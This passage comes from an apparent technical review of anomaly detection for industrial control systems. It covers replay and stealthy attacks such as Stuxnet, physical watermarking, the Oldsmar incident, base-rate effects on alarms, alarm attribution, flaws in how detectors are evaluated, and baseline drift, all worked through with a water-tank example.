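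Umer and colleagues checked these patterns in two further ways. They first searched the normal recording from 2015 second by second and found 3,026 of the patterns, or 2.6%, so those were not attacks. Recordings from 2019 and 2020 contained 2,472 and 1,707. They suggest that the counts differ because the recordings differ in length. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 2019 recording is 4% as long as the 2015 one but contains 82% as many of the patterns.

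Second, they chose 24 patterns at random and ran each on the real plant for two to seven minutes. Nineteen had an effect, such as a rising tank level or an overdose of chemicals. Two had no visible effect in that time. For the other three, the plant was already operating as the pattern described. Those three are 12.5% of the sample, compared with 2.6% in the recording. More of the 117,960 patterns may therefore be normal behaviour than the offline check suggests, though the sample is too small to estimate how many.

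The total also overstates how varied the patterns are. Each combines between 2 and 14 signals, so many must differ only by a valve or pump that has little to do with the result.

Even so, the study adds to the case for rules that link several signals, because many of the patterns combine states that are normal on their own. Wrong combinations can still push a reading out of range later. In one live test, the water level in the raw-water tank passed its 800 mm maximum, rose above 1,000 mm, and kept rising after the attack stopped. A range limit on the level would have caught that, but a rule linking the valve to the pump could have raised the alarm before the water rose. Umer and colleagues did not run any detectors on their patterns, so the share that would cross a learned boundary is unknown.

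### Stuxnet's recorded readings

The best-documented replay attack is Stuxnet, malware that targeted the thousands of centrifuges enriching uranium gas at Iran's Natanz plant. Even a moderate rise in pressure can damage these centrifuges, and an early version of Stuxnet, which someone submitted to a malware-scanning service in 2007, was built to raise that pressure.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes an attack in which malicious code placed itself between the controller's inputs and its normal program. The code recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and played them back in a loop for as long as the attack lasted. The normal program kept running on these false values, but its commands no longer reached the valves. The operators' screens and any alarm software received the same false values. Meanwhile, the code closed valves so that gas could flow in but not out.

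The code prepared to record much as an engineer would prepare to measure a baseline. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec report in *Stuxnet 0.5* that it first waited for the plant to reach a steady state, which could take about 30 days. It started recording only after checking that certain valves had stopped changing and that most of the pressures it monitored were within an expected range.

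These readings would all have been within limits on level, speed and joint movement, because they were recorded during normal operation. A detector like Duque Anton and Garth's would also miss them, since a replayed stretch is identical to an earlier one and so gets the most normal score possible. Real sensor noise hardly ever repeats exactly, so a check for identical stretches could find a 21-second loop, but not a recording long enough to play only once.

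Stuxnet's later and better-known attack, on the speed of the centrifuges, did not use the replay, though many accounts say it did. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about the malware. The later version suspended the controller's normal program for up to an hour, so any display that took rotor speeds from the controller would have kept showing the last values. These frozen readings could look normal because rotor speed, unlike the level in a tank, is normally constant. In one run the code raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute. In another it slowed the rotors almost to a stop and sped them up again. Langner points out that staff could have heard the second change if they had taken off their ear protection.

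### What a boundary guarantees

Studies have shown that attackers who know how a detector works can produce false readings that it accepts. The detectors fooled in these studies include several neural networks. Designers should therefore assume that some attacks will stay inside the boundaries and consider how much harm those attacks could do.

A boundary limits the size of an undetected deviation but doesn't prevent one. How useful that limit is depends on whether the deviation adds up over time. An undetected 5 cm offset in the level reading makes the water level wrong by 5 cm, however long it lasts, whereas an error in a flow reading accumulates in the tank.

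Suppose the tank's level sensor is away for repair and the controller calculates the level from the flow meters instead. The boundary on the flow reading allows an error of 0.02 cubic metres (20 litres) a minute. The largest undetected error in the level is then:

error in level = error in flow × time ÷ floor area

After 100 minutes, the error is 0.02 × 100 ÷ 2 = 1 metre, and the flow reading has stayed within its boundary the whole time. The tank could overflow after just 40 minutes, when the error reaches 40 cm, because the controller closes the valve at a calculated level of 80 cm and the rim is only 40 cm higher.

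The designer can also calculate the flow boundary from the time between manual checks. If somebody measures the water with a stick every eight hours, the error must stay below 40 cm for 480 minutes. The flow boundary would then have to be 0.4 × 2 ÷ 480 = 0.0017 cubic metres a minute, or 1.7 litres. That is less than 3% of the normal inflow, and a limit that tight may raise too many false alarms. Measuring every 40 minutes would allow the original 20 litres a minute, so the designer needs to choose the boundary and the frequency of the manual check together.

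Some designers exclude slow attacks from what their detectors are meant to catch. Ramanan and colleagues, whose system lets a regulator verify a utility's alarms, exclude attacks that require control of the equipment for weeks or months. They also assume that a deviation below a certain size can't cause material damage. That may be true of a single reading, but for a tank it holds only if the threshold accounts for how long the deviation lasts.

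### The worst undetected effect

The usual scores don't measure any of this. They count how many attacks in a fixed collection a detector finds, but an attacker who adapts to each threshold is never found, so every detector would score zero. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, propose measuring the harm that such an attacker can do. Their method has five steps:

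1. Choose a quantity that matters for safety, such as the level in a tank.
2. Set the detector's threshold.
3. Work out the largest deviation per unit of time that an attacker could cause without an alarm, assuming that the attacker knows the model and the threshold.
4. Run the detector on normal data and divide the length of the recording by the number of false alarms.
5. Repeat with other thresholds and plot the deviation against the time between false alarms.

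If two detectors have the same time between false alarms, the better one allows less deviation. Urbina and colleagues prefer to measure the time between false alarms rather than the false alarm rate, because a rate of 0.1% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the detector makes a decision and how rare attacks are.

The tank example shows how the measure can compare two detectors. Ignoring noise, the limit of ±1 cm on each residual allows an undetected error to grow by 1 cm a minute, reaching 40 cm after 40 minutes. The cumulative sum allows 2 cm once and then 0.4 cm a minute, so the error is at most 18 cm after 40 minutes. The error still grows, but it takes 95 minutes to reach 40 cm, more than twice as long as with the limit on each residual.

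Urbina and colleagues obtained a similar result on the plant that produced the SWaT data. The tank filled to 0.8 metres and overflowed at 1.1, so an attacker had to make the level reading wrong by 0.3 metres to make it overflow. They ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. With limits on single residuals, the attacker could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so low that it raised many false alarms. With a cumulative sum of residuals, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented the spill.

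They consider that false alarm rate tolerable, but it amounts to more than eight false alarms a day from one tank. The rate is also estimated from eight hours of normal data, which would contain only about three false alarms, so the true rate could be quite different.

A better model of the process also reduces the worst effect. In another stage of the same plant, acid keeps the water's pH near 7, and a pH below 5 damages the filter membranes. An attacker could push the pH below 5 without an alarm in less than three minutes against a linear model, but needed more than five minutes against the best nonlinear model. None of the models could prevent this indefinitely.

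Urbina and colleagues also recorded traffic from a large working water facility in the US with more than 100 controllers. When they predicted a signal from a closely related one as well as from its own past, an attacker who controlled only one of the two could cause less deviation without being detected. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can keep the residuals at zero while taking the plant into any state. No threshold can detect this, so other defences have to use something the attacker doesn't control.

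### Independent sensors, mass balances and safety limits

A float switch in the tank at 90 cm, wired straight to a bell, is an inexpensive example. During the slower ramp, the water would reach the switch after about 55 minutes, more than 80 minutes before the tank overflowed. The switch would also ring the bell during a full replay, because it responds to the water rather than to the controller's data. Warning of a tank that is running dry would take a second switch near the bottom.

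Adding sensors doesn't help if the same attack can falsify them all. At Natanz, the attackers also had to deal with additional pressure sensors, which would otherwise have triggered an alarm. According to Langner, they could use the same method on these because the sensors used the same products and logic. Duque Anton and Garth recommend comparing several sensors, preferably over separate channels.

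Engineers can apply the same idea to records of a single sensor from different places in the network. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) builds test attacks from SWaT data in which the supervisory records look harmless while the controller-level records show the manipulated values. A detector that reads only the historian cannot detect such an attack. Comparing the two sets of records would expose it, unless the attacker changed the value before it reached either set.

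A mass balance compares readings over a longer period. In the faulty flow reading example, two cubic metres of water are unaccounted for after 100 minutes. If the next treatment stage has its own meter and tank, the utility can compare what left the first tank with what arrived. To hide the difference, an attacker would have to falsify the readings of both stages consistently. Even meters that have not been tampered with have small errors that accumulate, so the balance needs a tolerance, and a slow enough leak or attack will stay within it.

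Safety limits that can't be changed over the network work even if every detector fails. An overflow pipe at 115 cm carries water away whatever the controller does, and a mechanical float valve can close the inlet without software. Urbina and colleagues could safely stage overflow attacks because the test plant had a drainage system.

A safety limit in software offers less protection. Stuxnet's first version attacked a protection system that isolated failing centrifuges and released excess pressure. Langner adds that safety systems often have redundant parts and checks on their code, but that their designers did not intend these to withstand a cyber attack.

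### A signal that a recording cannot answer

Where a second sensor is impractical, engineers can make replayed data easier to detect. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal to the controller's commands, which they later called a physical watermark. In normal operation, the plant's response to this signal shows up in the readings. Replayed readings contain the response to an older signal, so they don't match the current one. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compares a replay attack to intruders playing back recorded security video during a break-in.

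In *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, Liu, Mo and Johansson summarise the theory for systems with a linear model and normally distributed noise. Without the added signal, if the estimator and controller together satisfy a certain stability condition, the chance of an alarm during a replay settles at the false alarm rate, so the detector is no better than chance. If they don't, the detector eventually exposes the replay. When the condition holds, the added signal raises the average of the detector's statistic during a replay. Both this increase and the loss in control performance are proportional to the signal's variance.

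The tank gives an idea of the cost. Suppose the pump's speed is adjustable and the controller randomly adds or subtracts 2 litres a minute. This changes the level by 0.1 cm a minute, which is half the size of an average residual. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.25 cm. The number of minutes needed to tell the right response from no response, at three standard deviations, is:

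minutes = (3 × 0.25 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 56

A full tank takes 20 minutes to overflow with the valve held open, which is too slow. Changes of 8 litres a minute cut this to about four minutes, but the flow to the next stage then swings by 40% in each direction. A utility would probably choose the float switch.

Researchers have looked for versions that disturb the process less. In *Detection of replay attacks in cyber-physical systems using a frequency-based signature*, Sánchez, Rotondo and colleagues add a sine wave with a changing frequency and check whether that frequency appears in the readings. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends the calculation of benefits and drawbacks to nonlinear systems. Liu and colleagues also describe a method that transforms each sensor's output before it crosses the network and reverses the transformation on arrival. This doesn't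 disturb the process, but it requires equipment at the sensor.

All of these methods depend on a secret. An attacker who can observe the added signal can work out the response the detector expects, and Liu and colleagues cite research in which more capable attackers defeated the original scheme. Stuxnet's position inside the controller suggests that the controller under suspicion should neither generate the signal nor check the response.

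Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, apply the method to a simulated robot arm that uses camera images to avoid a person's arm. Their system adds a weaker signal when an attack seems less likely, so that the signal disturbs the robot's movement less. If signs of an attack persist, a second controller takes over and brings the robot arm smoothly to a stop. Instead of camera images, this controller uses measurements of the robot arm's position and speed, which the researchers assume the attacker can't falsify.

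## How far an alarm is evidence of an attack

The fifth premise is that operators can tell an alarm that an attack caused from one that a fault or a legitimate change caused. Suppose the tank's inlet valve is open and the level has read 62 cm for ten minutes. At the usual flows it should rise 2 cm a minute, so the residual has been outside its ±1 cm boundary since the first minute. At least five events could produce this reading:

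| Cause | What happened | True level | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The sensor stuck | Rising | A higher level on a measuring stick, and nothing unusual in the logs |
| Maintenance | A technician froze the sensor's output to calibrate it | Rising | A work order for that morning |
| Mistake | Somebody left a drain valve open, which loses 40 litres a minute | Steady | Inlet and outlet meters that differ by 40 litres a minute |
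| New operating mode | The pump now delivers 60 litres a minute | Steady | A new pump speed in the command log |
| Attack | An intruder is replacing the reading | Rising | A different value on the sensor's own display, or an unknown device on the network |

### Evidence from outside the reading

Measuring the water level with a stick divides these causes into two groups. If the water is at 62 cm, the reading is right and the process has changed. If the water is higher, the reading is wrong, but the measurement can't show whether a fault, a technician or an intruder is responsible. A second sensor gives the same information faster.

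Wolsing distinguishes attacks from faults and mistakes by intention, which a level reading doesn't show. Operators have to infer it from records of what people and computers did. If a pump runs faster because someone changed its setting, a command log shows which account made the change and when. But an intruder with a stolen password appears in the log as an employee, and one who falsifies a reading may not issue any command.

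Network records can help determine whether an attack caused an alarm. Lamberts and colleagues explain that detectors on network traffic tend to find malicious access and intercepted messages, while detectors on process data find the physical consequence of an attack, however the attacker got in. An unknown device that connected a minute before the reading froze would be much stronger evidence of an attack than the frozen reading alone. The absence of such a device is weaker evidence against an attack, because malicious code already inside the controller, like Stuxnet's, may not need a new connection.

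The physical pattern of the readings can also help tell an attack from a fault, though it is easy to read too much into it. A tank can't lose 26 cm of water in a second, so a drop that fast means the data are wrong, but either a loose wire or an attacker could cause it. A fault is a less likely explanation when the level, valve state and both flows agree but a float switch shows the tank is nearly full, because separate parts rarely fail in ways that match.

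The usual test data are of little use for judging whether an alarm indicates an attack or a fault. SWaT labels each reading as normal or as part of an attack, with no label for faults, and Lamberts and colleagues left fault detection out of their survey. A detector can therefore score well without anyone having checked whether its alarms help an operator tell attacks from faults.

### The Oldsmar water plant, 2021

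Whether an unusual event was an attack can remain uncertain for a long time, as it did at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, a small Florida city. *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021), released by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office on 8 February 2021, reported that an unknown suspect had gained remote access to the plant twice on 5 February. The first session, at 8:00, raised no concern because supervisors regularly logged in remotely. At 13:30 an operator saw a remote user open the controls for sodium hydroxide, which reduces the water's acidity, and raise the setting. The operator immediately changed it back.

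Good Morning America reported that, according to the sheriff, the setting had gone from about 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Al Braithwaite, then the city manager, said pH alarms would have alerted staff in time even if nobody had noticed the change, according to ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021). The water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the supply system.

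Two years later Braithwaite gave a different account of the cause. Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) reported that he called the incident a "non-event" that was over in two minutes. He told a conference that the FBI had investigated for four months and concluded that the attack "didn't happen". In FOX 13's *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago*, he said the employee credited with catching the change had probably made it himself by "banging on his keyboard".

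The FBI itself was more cautious, saying that it was "not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. That is a weaker claim than saying no intrusion took place, but the ABC Action News headline, *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened*, attributes the stronger claim to the FBI. The sheriff's office said at the time that its case was still open.

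A third explanation came early on from WaterISAC, which suggested that an authorized user had meant to change 100 to 110 or 111 and had not deleted the old zeros, according to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*. That error would produce 11,000 or 11,100, the two figures that appear in the reports. The match is suggestive, but it doesn't show who entered the number.

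An employee's error now looks more likely than an outside attack at Oldsmar. The public evidence for an error is still thin, because most of it is Braithwaite's summary of an investigation that the FBI has described in one sentence. Wolsing and colleagues used Oldsmar as their example in 2022 when they argued that real attacks can be crude, but it no longer supports that argument well.

The incident still supports putting a limit on the setting, because restoring the old value was the right response in every version of the story. The later decisions depend on the cause. An intrusion calls for shutting off remote access and searching the network, while a typing error calls for a control screen that rejects 11,100. The pH alarms could not have helped with that choice, because they react to the chemical regardless of who added it, but a log that tied each remote session to one person might have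 helped.

### How rare attacks make most alarms false

Even without faults and typing errors, most alarms may be false simply because attacks are rare. The share of alarmed minutes that belong to an attack is:

share = (a × d) ÷ [a × d + (1 − a) × f]

Here a is the share of all minutes in which an attack is under way, d is the share of those minutes that the detector flags, and f is the false alarm rate, or the share of normal minutes that it flags. Suppose a plant is under attack for 60 minutes a year and d is 90%, so the detector flags 54 of those minutes. The other 525,540 minutes of the year are normal. If f is 0.1%, the detector also flags about 526 of them, so only 54 of the 580 flagged minutes fall during an attack.

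| False alarm rate per minute | False alarm minutes a year | Real share if the detector flags 90% of attacked minutes | Real share if it flags 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,255 | 1% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 526 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 53 | 51% | 36% |
| 0.001% | 5 | 91% | 85% |

The share of alarms caused by attacks depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a detector that flags all 60 attacked minutes would raise that share only from 9% to 10%.

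Axelsson (2000) made this argument for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is that people who see that a test is 99% accurate tend to forget how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector flagged all 20 of those records, its false alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

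Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. He also mentions old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

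The calculation for minutes without an alarm is only slightly more reassuring. One minute in 8,760 belongs to an attack, and among minutes when the 90% detector raises no alarm, the share falls to about one in 87,500. A minute without an alarm is therefore very likely to be free of attacks, but mainly because attacks are rare. The absence of an alarm is no evidence against attacks that stay inside the boundaries.

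Equipment faults make an alarm even weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose that faults affect another 600 minutes a year and that the detector also flags 90% of those. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the share of alarmed minutes that belong to an attack drops from 9% to 5%. If the engineers eliminated every false alarm, 540 of the remaining 594 alarmed minutes would still come from faults, and the attack share would be 9%. Better boundaries can't raise that share, because the faults really do push the data outside them. The fault alarms are still useful, because the equipment needs repair.

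All these shares depend on the assumed 60 minutes, which is only a guess for any particular plant. An alarm is more likely to indicate an attack during a campaign like that of July 2026 than in a quiet year.

### Grouping alarms and adding evidence

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised a wider objection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its examples, but new attacks don't resemble them. Mistakes also have serious consequences in security, and somebody still has to work out what an unusual event means for the site. Slides from a Stanford course that draws on their paper list several remedies, including narrowing the detector's task, combining data over suitable intervals, processing alerts before an analyst sees them, and giving the analyst more context.

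A water plant behaves more regularly than an office network, but an alarm alone still isn't enough to tell whether an attack occurred. The frozen reading, for example, has five possible causes.

One reply to the base-rate argument is that nobody investigates individual minutes. Grouping the minutes into events does reduce the work, but it doesn't make any one alarm more believable. Suppose the 60 attacked minutes belong to a single attack, and the false alarms come in bouts of about ten minutes because whatever causes them takes a while to pass. The 526 false minutes then make up about 53 bouts, so the operators have 54 events to investigate in a year, or roughly one a week, which is manageable. However, the share of alarms that are real falls from 9% to 2%, because the attack also counts only once.

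Waiting for several alarms in a row can make an attack a more likely explanation, but only by filtering out brief disturbances. If false alarms were independent and had a 0.1% chance of occurring each minute, three in a row would occur about once in 1,900 years. A disturbance that caused false alarms for ten minutes straight would still produce three in a row every time.

A second source of evidence makes an alarm much more reliable. Suppose a network monitor flags 90% of attacked minutes and 1% of all others, and its errors are independent of those of the process detector. About 49 attacked minutes and five normal ones would then set off both detectors, so the share of alarms that are real would rise from 9% to 90%. Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because a technician who plugs in a laptop to calibrate the level sensor may set off both detectors at once. Comparing alarms with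 the maintenance schedule can help identify such cases.

Wolsing's dissertation, defended in January 2026, reports that combining several detectors can find more attacks with fewer false alarms. Detectors respond to the same attack at different times, so he also tested a method that converts their alarms to a common form before combining them. But detectors that read the same process data will share some errors, and a sensor fault can make all of them wrong.

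### Naming the sensor behind an alarm

Attribution means tracing an alarm to a particular signal, which helps operators look for the cause faster. This is harder for a detector that combines many signals, because the signal with the largest share of the total error may not be the one that the attacker changed. For example, when an attacker freezes a tank's level reading, the controller keeps the tank's valve open too long, and the valve signal may then show a larger error than the level reading.

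In an earlier, smaller test, Kravchik and Shabtai traced eight of ten SWaT attacks to the right place by looking at the signals with the largest errors. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) used 156 manipulations of single signals: 43 from SWaT, 24 from WADI and 89 that they created in a simulated chemical plant. They ranked the signals by error at the first alarm.

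| Detector | Manipulated signal ranked first | Manipulated signal in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction from a signal's own past | 8% | 35% |
| PASAD | 18% | 47% |
| Convolutional neural network | 39% | 68% |
| GRU neural network | 30% | 72% |
| LSTM neural network | 24% | 66% |

These percentages cover only the attacks that each detector found. The linear model and PASAD process each signal separately, which probably explains why they did worse. When a manipulation causes other signals in the plant to change, these detectors cannot distinguish those signals from the manipulated one.

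Fung and colleagues also tried eight methods from other areas of machine learning. A saliency map, for instance, measures how much a small change in each input would alter the total error. LEMNA makes many slightly altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the detector's responses. At the first alarm, the best of these methods did worse than ranking by error.

Timing caused much of the problem. The neural networks checked 50 seconds of data at a time. If an alarm came right after the attack began, most of that data was normal, and if it came late, other signals had already drifted. In one SWaT attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor led part of the plant to shut down, and the detector raised its alarm more than 100 seconds after the manipulation began. When Fung and colleagues gave LEMNA the 50 seconds that began with the attack, the manipulated signal ranked on average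 8 to 11% of the way down the list, compared with about 24% before. For SWaT's 51 signals, that is roughly fifth place instead of twelfth.

An operator doesn't know when an attack began, so this result is mainly useful for investigations afterwards. For live use, the best option was a weighted average of three methods, computed 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. Even with good timing, manipulated on-off equipment was hard to trace. LEMNA placed manipulated sensors about 8% of the way down the list, but manipulated on-off valves and pumps 25 to 29% of the way down, which is a problem for a plant like the one with the tank. Small manipulations were also harder to trace than large ones.

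Fung and colleagues asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate the usefulness of such lists from 1 to 5. A list of five signals scored 4.1 if it omitted the right one in 10% of attacks, 2.6 if it did so in 30%, and 1.6 if it did so in 50%. On SWaT, the LSTM's error ranking omitted the right signal in about 50% of attacks, and the best combination did so in about 30%. Seven people are too few for precise ratings, but the methods fell well short of what they wanted.

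*System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) describes a newer approach that tries to explain the alarm in words. A detector learns how sensors behave for each combination of valve and pump states. A language model then connects a deviation to a likely valve or pump and suggests what the operator should check. The checks are sensible because they let the operator test the diagnosis before acting on it. However, the evidence for the explanations is qualitative, so it doesn't show how often they identify the right component.

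Even perfect attribution would not settle the fifth premise. A technician who knows that the level sensor triggered the alarm knows where to go, but not whether the sensor is stuck or someone has falsified its readings, because either would put it at the top of the list.

### Why published scores look better than the plant's alarms will

About 12% of the rows in SWaT's test data belong to attacks. A detector that flags 90% of those rows and 1% of the normal ones has a precision of 92% on that data. In the plant with 60 attacked minutes a year, the same detector has a precision of 1%. Both figures are correct, but attacks are much rarer in the plant, so a utility can't expect the precision reported in a paper to hold in its control room.

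Many developers also choose settings using the same attacks on which they then report a score. The earlier test of TABOR's settings showed that this choice can account for most of a published result.

A practice called point adjustment can make even a useless detector look good. If the detector flags at least one reading during an attack, the evaluator counts every reading in that attack as detected. Suppose a test record lasts 1,000 minutes and contains one attack of 100 minutes, and a detector raises alarms at random in 5% of minutes:

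| | Attacked minutes counted as found | False alarm minutes | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adjustment | 5 | 45 | 10% | 5% | 0.07 |
| With point adjustment | 100 | 45 | 69% | 100% | 0.82 |

A detector that raises alarms at random has a 99.4% chance of hitting a 100-minute attack at least once, so with the adjustment it is almost certain to get full credit for a long attack. The idea behind the adjustment is reasonable, since an operator needs only one alarm to start looking. But it credits the detector with 95 minutes that it never flagged, while false alarms are not multiplied in the same way. Counting whole attacks and separate false alarms avoids this. The random detector would then have found one attack out of one, but a false alarm about every 20 minutes would show that it is a poor detector.

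Even without adjustment, the F1 score favours long alarms, as the Gradient rule's low score showed. Wolsing gives an example in which two detectors each find one of two attacks. Their F1 scores are 0.31 and 0.50, because the second detector's alarm starts sooner and covers more of the attack. A time-aware measure gives them closer scores, 0.43 and 0.49. He adds that the first detector's false alarm might be a late response to the attack it seemed to miss. Whether it counts as an error depends on how long the plant takes to show the attack's effects.

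The choice of measure can change which method performs best. Lenz and colleagues compared ways of sorting continuous readings into a few classes, a step that some detectors need. One method had the best accuracy, another had the best recall, and a third did best on measures that combine timing and detection, according to Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*.

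The datasets also allow little checking of detectors. SWaT's organisers recorded each attack only once, so a detector may have found an attack only because of the conditions that day. Wolsing considers WADI and BATADAL nearly useless for judging how well a detector finds a particular class of attack, because they contain few attacks and no repetitions. Testing on several plants would help, but the 609 publications that Lamberts and colleagues reviewed used an average of only 1.3 datasets each.

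### Attacks left out of training

The usual test for detectors that learn from labelled attacks also doesn't show whether they can find new kinds of attack. It splits one recording at random, so the same kinds appear in the training and test data. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested detectors on unfamiliar attacks using the miniature gas pipeline data mentioned earlier, which contain 35 types of attack in seven categories. They removed one type or category from the training data, trained the detector on the rest, and tested whether it found the missing attacks. They repeated this for every type and category with three detectors: a random forest, a support vector machine, and a neural network that reads a sequence in both directions.

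Detection rates for some types of attack dropped to between 3.2% and 14.7%. When the researchers left the whole category of commands that change the controller's parameters out of training, the random forest's detection rate for that category fell from 97.8% to 2.2%. Precision hardly changed, so someone watching only precision would not have noticed the drop.

Some unseen attacks were still easy to detect. The random forest and the neural network found almost all commands with malicious function codes, which tell a device what kind of operation to perform. Another group of attacks sent random pressure readings. Two of its three types sent impossible values, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, and the detectors generally found them without having trained on them. The third type sent mostly values within the pipeline's normal range, such as 7.52, and all three detectors found far fewer of these attacks.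 A simple range check would probably also have caught the first two types and missed most of the third.

Kus and colleagues conclude that these detectors behave more like lists of known attacks than like models of normal operation. Their evidence covers only one small pipeline and three detectors. They had hoped to include four other recent detectors but couldn't obtain the code or reproduce the results.

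This criticism applies to training on attacks, so it doesn't apply directly to a baseline learned from normal data. If anything, it supports using one. But Kus and colleagues note that detectors trained only on normal data generally find fewer attacks and raise more false alarms. Developers who choose thresholds using the test attacks also make a milder form of the same error, because they fit the threshold to attacks that may never happen at the plant.

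### Alarms in working plants

The evidence from working plants consists mostly of interviews. In a 2024 study by Fung and colleagues, participants complained of false alarms that led to "wild goose chases" and of alerts with too little context to trace a cause. For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025), Fung, Zeng and Bauer interviewed 18 practitioners, who often struggled with tasks beyond detection, such as diagnosing an alarm. Plants don't commonly use AI detectors, partly because of limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology.

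Storm and Hagen, in *Practical Barriers in Implementing Intrusion Detection Systems in Control Systems*, list intrusion detection among the essential measures that the industry has yet to adopt widely in control systems. They studied why, using audit reports and interviews with five security experts at Norwegian electric utilities.

A utility that installs a detector can improve on these general figures by recording the cause of every alarm. Erbacher, in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that false alarms should be analyzed as thoroughly as real ones. For the tank, a year of such records might show that 30 of 50 alarms came from a sticking sensor, 15 from unannounced maintenance, and five from unknown causes. The utility could then replace the sensor, require technicians to announce their work, and concentrate on investigating the five unexplained alarms.

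## When normal operation changes after the baseline is set

Drift is a lasting change in how a plant normally operates. The baseline still describes the old process, so an alarm may start on a particular day and recur many times a day, even though nothing is broken and nobody has attacked the plant. A utility that records the cause of every alarm may notice this pattern. Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, in *DAICS*, name replaced devices and altered workflows among the causes of drift in industrial plants, and warn that it can lead to a considerable number of false alarms.

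### A worn pump, a new set value and a recalibrated sensor

The pump drew 20 litres a minute from the tank when the engineers recorded the baseline. If the rate falls to 18 litres a minute, the readings still stay within the boundaries. Below about 17, the tank fills so quickly that the valve stays open for less than the 14-minute lower limit. This triggers the same alarm every cycle, about 29 times a day.

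Changing a set value has a more sudden effect. If operators want more water in reserve and raise the upper set value from 80 to 85 cm, the level peaks at about 87 cm. That is above the boundary of 84 cm, so the plant gets about 27 alarms a day from the first day.

Recalibration can be harder to detect. Suppose again that the level sensor has read 5 cm too high for years. When a technician corrects it, the reading drops by 5 cm and raises one alarm. The controller then keeps the real water 5 cm higher than before, and the reading runs from 49 to 82 cm, as in the training record. Only a baseline that links the level to another signal would show the change. If a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank also measures the depth, the usual difference between the two readings shifts permanently by 5 cm.

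*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on attacks in network traffic, distinguishes data drift from concept drift. In data drift, familiar behaviours become more or less frequent, as when busy mornings become more common in summer. In concept drift, the behaviours themselves change. Concept drift is harder to notice because it can happen without changing the distribution of the data, as with the recalibrated sensor.

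### Drift, rare events and slow attacks

Waiting a day or two usually separates drift from a rare normal event, because the event will have ended. A filter wash takes 20 minutes and a start-up keeps the level below its boundary for about 16 minutes, whereas the new set value is still there the next day. For events that recur, slides from the U.S. Department of Energy propose "micro-baselines", small separate baselines for single events such as opening a breaker or doing a particular maintenance job. The main baseline can then stay as it is.

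Waiting longer doesn't show whether a change is drift or a slow attack. Suppose a drain valve starts to leak 6 litres a minute. The level then rises 1.7 cm a minute instead of 2, and falls 1.3 cm a minute instead of 1. The slow ramp described earlier, in which an attacker makes the reading fall a further 0.3 cm behind the true level each minute, produces the same readings. The leak wastes water, while the attack overflows the tank in two hours and 20 minutes. Checking the level with a measuring stick would tell them apart, because the sensor reading matches the true level during the leak but not during the attack.

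Some recent detectors focus on how long a deviation lasts. *Digital Twin Degradation* (2026) describes one that accumulates anomaly scores over time to ignore brief mismatches caused by delayed or missing data. It isn't designed to determine whether such delays, an attack or both caused an inconsistency. A worn pump also causes a lasting deviation, so this detector could treat it as an attack.

*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) tests an early-warning method for drones. In one of the two slow attacks tested, the bias of the accelerometer and gyroscope grew during the flight, and the method gave a warning well before a residual-based detector did. But ageing sensors can also develop a bias, so an earlier warning gives staff more time but doesn't identify the cause.

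### Four update policies

An old baseline can flood operators with alarms, and an updated one may learn an attack as normal. How bad each problem is depends on the update policy. Suppose the engineers relearn the tank's level boundaries every night from the last four weeks, always 2 cm beyond the lowest and highest readings. The table compares this rolling window with three alternatives, looking only at the level boundary:

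| Policy | Operators raise the set value to 85 cm | An attacker raises the set value by 2 cm a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | About 27 alarms a day, indefinitely | Alarm on the second day |
| Rolling window | Alarms on the first day only | No alarm before the water reaches the rim on day 19 |
| Rolling window, paused while alarms last | About 27 alarms a day, indefinitely | No alarm before the water reaches the rim on day 19 |
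| Update approved by a person after a recorded change | No alarms if the engineers adjust the boundary beforehand | Alarm on the second day |

Pausing baseline updates during alarms works poorly here because the legitimate change raises alarms and is kept out of the baseline, while the slow attack raises none and is absorbed into it. Pausing works better against an abrupt attack, which raises alarms before its data can enter the window used to update the baseline.

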